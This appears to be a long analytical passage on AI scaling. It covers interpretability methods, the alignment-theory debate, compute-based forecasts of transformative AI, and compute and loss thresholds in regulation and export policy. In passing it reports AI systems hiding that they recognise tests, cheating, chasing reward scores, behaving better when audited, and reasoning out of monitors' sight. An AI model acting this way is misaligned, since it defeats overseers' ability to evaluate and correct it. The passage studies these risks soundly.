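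*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading of a model's internal states. It trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state. This approach is close to what the bitter lesson recommends. The descriptions became more informative with training, and during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

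Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks the field gave up too early on reading neurons directly. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable. Using better tools and a newer model, he estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons' positive and negative sides have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also trained versions of an image network that differed 300-fold in size, and could read all of them. A small version might have one neuron for cars, and a large one a separate neuron for each kind of car. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds, size alone does not make the parts of a network unreadable, though knowing what each neuron does is still far from predicting what billions of them will do together.

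Meanwhile, the need for ways to look inside models has grown. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve. His team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months.

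### The case for understanding first

Theory-first researchers distrust the whole inference because, they argue, a scalable method that nobody understands will scale its errors too. More data and compute remove random mistakes but don't correct a wrong training target. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trial and error handles most engineering problems well, so the dangerous ones are those it can't handle, mainly because nobody notices the failure. In his view, training on human approval makes this worse because it rewards a system for hiding problems as well as for fixing them.

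The robot that pretended to grasp is a small example of such hiding, and people caught it only because they could look from another angle. The cheating by automated researchers also supports Wentworth, because it surprised the designers. Good behaviour in current models is weak evidence against him. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

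But theoretical research may also take too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the best-known theory-first group, concluded in early 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough, and shifted to arguing for a halt to the most advanced AI development. No developer trains its models with a method derived from a general theory of alignment. Developers instead use feedback and written principles, which have made today's models far more useful and better behaved.

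The disagreement is about whether serious failures will show up in systems weak enough to study. If they do, developers can keep improving methods by experiment, as engineers improved steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics. If some failures appear only in systems that can conceal them, experiments on weaker models will miss them, and developers would need a reason to trust a method before using it. Some theorists want to provide that reason without giving up scale. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, is looking for mathematical explanations of networks' behaviour that a computer could find automatically, using an amount of computation that grows no faster than the amount needed to train the network.

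## How belief in scaling shaped AI risk forecasts and policy

Alignment researchers have until very capable systems arrive to find methods that work. The scaling hypothesis suggests a way to estimate when that will be. If ability grows with compute, a forecaster can guess how much compute a dangerous system needs and work out when a developer could afford it. Governments can then watch for training runs of about that size. Any mistake in the scaling assumption or the estimates carries through to the rules based on them.

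### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She tried to predict when "transformative AI", with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. She estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain with the algorithms of 2020, whereas Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run one.

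Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The smallest starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. The largest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, covers every animal nervous system in evolutionary history. She gave 65% of the weight to three anchors in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They extrapolate from existing networks to estimate how many training examples it would need, and differ in how long the network must work before it learns whether it did well. If that takes a day instead of a second, each example takes 86,400 times as much compute.

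She then forecast when someone could pay for the training. The last column compares her assumptions with estimates by Epoch AI, including those from Ho and colleagues' study of algorithms.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubled about every 21 months from 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years up to 1% of GDP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 (Grok 4) |
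| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every two to three years | Doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 |

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At Cotra's rate, that figure would double 12 times by 2050, to 4 × 10²⁰. Spending would by then have reached its cap, roughly $500 billion in a $50 trillion economy, so the largest run could use 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency also doubled 12 times, that run would be equivalent to about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra gave roughly even odds that around this much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, and her median date was about 2050.

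Her assumptions about hardware and spending were fairly accurate. They imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4. According to a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten Podcast, her premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was twenty years too late. The biggest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Over ten years, efficiency grows 16-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but almost 33,000-fold if it doubles every eight months. With the faster rate and her other inputs unchanged, the calculation above reaches the same level in about 2035 instead of 2050.

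Cotra had revised her own forecast long before this retrospective. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and progress had surprised her. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, which favours the anchors that require less compute.

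Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole method in a 2021 dialogue, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that almost nothing about the needs of one can be inferred from the needs of the other, and that a new design could make the estimate obsolete at once. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but still values the method for setting limits on the date. Later results are consistent with both views. The computation required depended heavily on algorithms, as Yudkowsky said, and models reached remarkable abilities with far less than 10³⁵ FLOP, which fits Karnofsky's reading of the estimate as a limit. But a limit that may be decades too late is of little use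 to someone deciding how urgently to act.

### From loss to a date

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to avoid biology altogether. Their Direct Approach (2023) starts from the loss of language models and asks how long a model could write before a judge noticed that it wasn't human. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains the mathematics. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, which on average equals the gap between the model's loss L and the lowest possible loss L∞. A judge who wants odds of ten to one therefore needs about

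T = s × ln 10 / (L − L∞)

tokens. The factor s allows for the fact that people notice less than a perfect judge would. Using Chinchilla's scaling law and GPT-4's estimated compute, the gap is about 0.136 nats, so a perfect judge needs 17 tokens. If people are 53 times slower, they need about 900.

If a model could write whole scientific papers that expert reviewers could not tell from human ones, it could presumably do much of a scientist's work. The formula gives the loss a model would need to reach to do this, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss. Adding assumptions about prices, investment and algorithms gives a date. Barnett and Besiroglu's web model lets users choose these assumptions.

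The gap shrinks so slowly that each doubling in the length of convincing text takes about 90 times as much compute. Liu calculated that scaling up GPT until it could write convincing papers would cost about 200 years of the world's GDP, and concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

The result is also extremely sensitive to s, which nobody had measured. An internal poll gave a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Raising s from about 10 to 290 multiplies the compute needed by more than three billion. Liu estimated s at 5 to 14, using an online game in which people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot.

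Barnett and Besiroglu presented their compute figure as an upper bound because a method requiring less compute might exist. Developers found one by adding reinforcement learning to pretrained models, which then proved famous theorems long before scaling could have made their prose indistinguishable from a mathematician's. Indistinguishability is a stricter test than the work requires, since a proof can be correct even if every reader can tell that a machine wrote it.

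### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler method in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He counted orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much. He also allowed for what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools. His best guess was that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4.

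To turn this into a forecast, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size might produce something like an expert researcher. He called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that millions of automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

The compute trend held for the largest training runs. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, estimated training compute grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, at most five times GPT-4's estimated compute, which means that algorithms and post-training contributed far more of the gain than his even split suggested. The comparison with schoolchildren was the weakest part of his argument. Models now do mathematics that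 no person had managed but still fail at some ordinary office work, so their abilities don't match those of a person of any age.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, turned similar trends into a month-by-month story. A fictional company automates coding in March 2027, uses AI to speed up its research, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and four times as fast by March 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling by October 2026, lies between the two.

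The scenario also has the leading company start pulling away from its rivals in late 2025, because better data and better research build on each other, but several developers stayed close together. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its old one.

That model used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

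Most people outside these circles expect much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, and an AI that can replace programmers need not outperform lawyers, managers and therapists. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI would advance after it can replace programmers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated research to close the remaining gaps quickly, while someone who expects each occupation to present its own obstacles will give a later date. The panel also answered before most of the year's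 mathematical results. Neither group has a long enough record of accurate forecasts to settle the matter, though forecasters have had to revise predictions made since 2020 more often because AI progressed faster than expected than because it progressed more slowly.

### How compute became the thing regulated

Lawmakers needed a way to single out the most capable models without covering every small company. The laws mostly settled on training compute.

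| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The US order required developers to report on training and safety tests. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", so the model's provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety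 framework. New York's law is similar.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter because it tracks a model's loss and abilities, developers can estimate it before training begins, and it is hard to reduce without weakening the model. They would use the threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions it needs. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar case for compute as a trigger for regulation.

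A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is attractive partly because reaching it is expensive. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 69 million hours to perform that much computation. At $2 an hour, that comes to nearly $140 million, so a university or small start-up is unlikely to cross the threshold.

Sara Hooker made the main case against compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a number fixed in law. Better data, extra computation during use and training on a larger model's answers can all make a small model more capable. When she wrote, hardly any model in use exceeded the thresholds, so the rules did nothing about harms that existing models could cause. She favoured updating the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

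A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. It covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Better algorithms also allow models with dangerous abilities to be trained with less compute than the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Raising the threshold solves the excess coverage but misses more models with dangerous abilities.

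The clearest evidence for Hooker's view came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish expects the change to bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than its rivals', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

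Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter, so this does not refute their argument. A compute threshold can flag some harmless models because later tests can clear them, but dangerous models that fall below the threshold never reach those tests. Their argument therefore also supports setting the threshold low and revising it often, which is difficult when it is written into a statute.

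### Chips as a policy lever

The same belief underlies export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. If capable models need enormous compute, a country without the chips should fall behind. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments' plans for frontier AI largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the way to build more advanced systems, and that the shift to reasoning during use puts this assumption in doubt.

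US export controls on AI have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing requirements to most of the world and covered the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The change did not cover Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

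DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Training the base model behind R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (37 billion parameters used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens), a third of the EU's threshold. Yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning. Amodei replied in January 2025 that efficient methods make export controls more important, because a company that gets more from each chip gains more from having a million of them. This is a fair point about who leads, but the same methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, so it is less reassuring about what a country or company with few chips can do.

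Verification of any international agreement has the same weakness. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's figures bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Its example was Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal to make algorithmic advances public, which assumes that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. But 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days, and a hidden site of that size is much more plausible than one with a million chips.

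Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. Nesov estimated that even the new methods would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5. If so, monitoring could still work for the most dangerous systems, but only until the next large improvement in efficiency.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit on loss would avoid this weakness, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes the essay). In November he proposed slowing down by having each company commit not to train a model below a certain loss until the company's ability to understand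 and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests because it summarizes many abilities in one number and stays informative after models have mastered the tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could be an early sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Cotra, who had earlier used compute to forecast AI timelines, called loss a natural metric for such limits in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

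The proposal is still only an outline. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that it specifies no threshold, no safety milestone and no one to check compliance. The threshold would be especially hard to choose because scaling laws don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared limits but gave three drawbacks of basing them on loss.

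One problem with a limit on loss is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much improvement loss misses. He fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to each model's release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise among the best open models.

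If this holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers exactly, because the models he studied came from companies that were free to improve their pretraining. Companies under a cap would move people and chips into post-training, which could push the rate above 52% unless post-training has limits of its own. Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, because it would turn two years of preparation into four, which is more than most proposals have achieved.

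Kaplan also warned that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could be arbitrarily capable. By contrast, according to 机器之心, Kaplan argued that a company that wants to look weak on a test of finished models must sell a worse product or lie. Auditors with access to the model might detect some manipulation of the loss, but the proposal would then depend on the auditors as much as on the metric.

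His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to chase scores. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan compared four models from the same round of post-training. On an automated audit where lower scores are better, they scored as follows:

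| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited. On the other side, Kaplan accepts that models with lower loss can do more without writing out reasoning that could be monitored, but he expects the models monitoring them to improve too. The evidence so far doesn't show which danger is greater, and a company that believes in strong pretraining has a stake in the answer.

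Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure what finished models can do, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators with access similar to employees' would test models before release. Anthropic's proposed pause between training a model and using it for research would give them time to run these tests.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total compute that companies use to make AI more capable. This would cover the experiments that discover better algorithms as well as the final training run, but someone would have to decide which work counts. Their definition errs towards counting too much, so that a company can't escape the limit by relabelling its research as safety work.

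### Whether the belief fulfils itself

Some critics argue that all these forecasts help bring about what they predict. Investors who believe in scaling pay for larger models, and the resulting progress looks like confirmation. For example, after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name to bet on its predictions, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

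The charge is right about spending. Cotra's forecast of a billion-dollar training run could come true only if someone decided to pay for one, and OpenAI had raised its money by arguing that larger models would be better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on this computing power, and much of the hardware would not exist without a widespread belief in scaling.

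Money can't make a model's loss follow a power law. Baidu's researchers found power laws before anyone had invested billions in scaling, and GPT-4.5 disappointed many people despite its cost. Investment lets researchers test the hypothesis at larger scales, where it can still fail.

Belief in scaling can hide alternatives by drawing nearly all the chips and researchers to large neural networks. This is an industry-wide version of Hooker's hardware lottery. The success of scaling therefore shows that it works, but not that it was the only or cheapest way.

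Investors can't fund scaling on belief alone indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so they could grow for a few years by taking a larger share. It estimates that continued scaling after that would require a transformation of the economy. Forecasts that extend the growth of compute into the 2030s therefore assume that AI will by then earn enough to pay for it.
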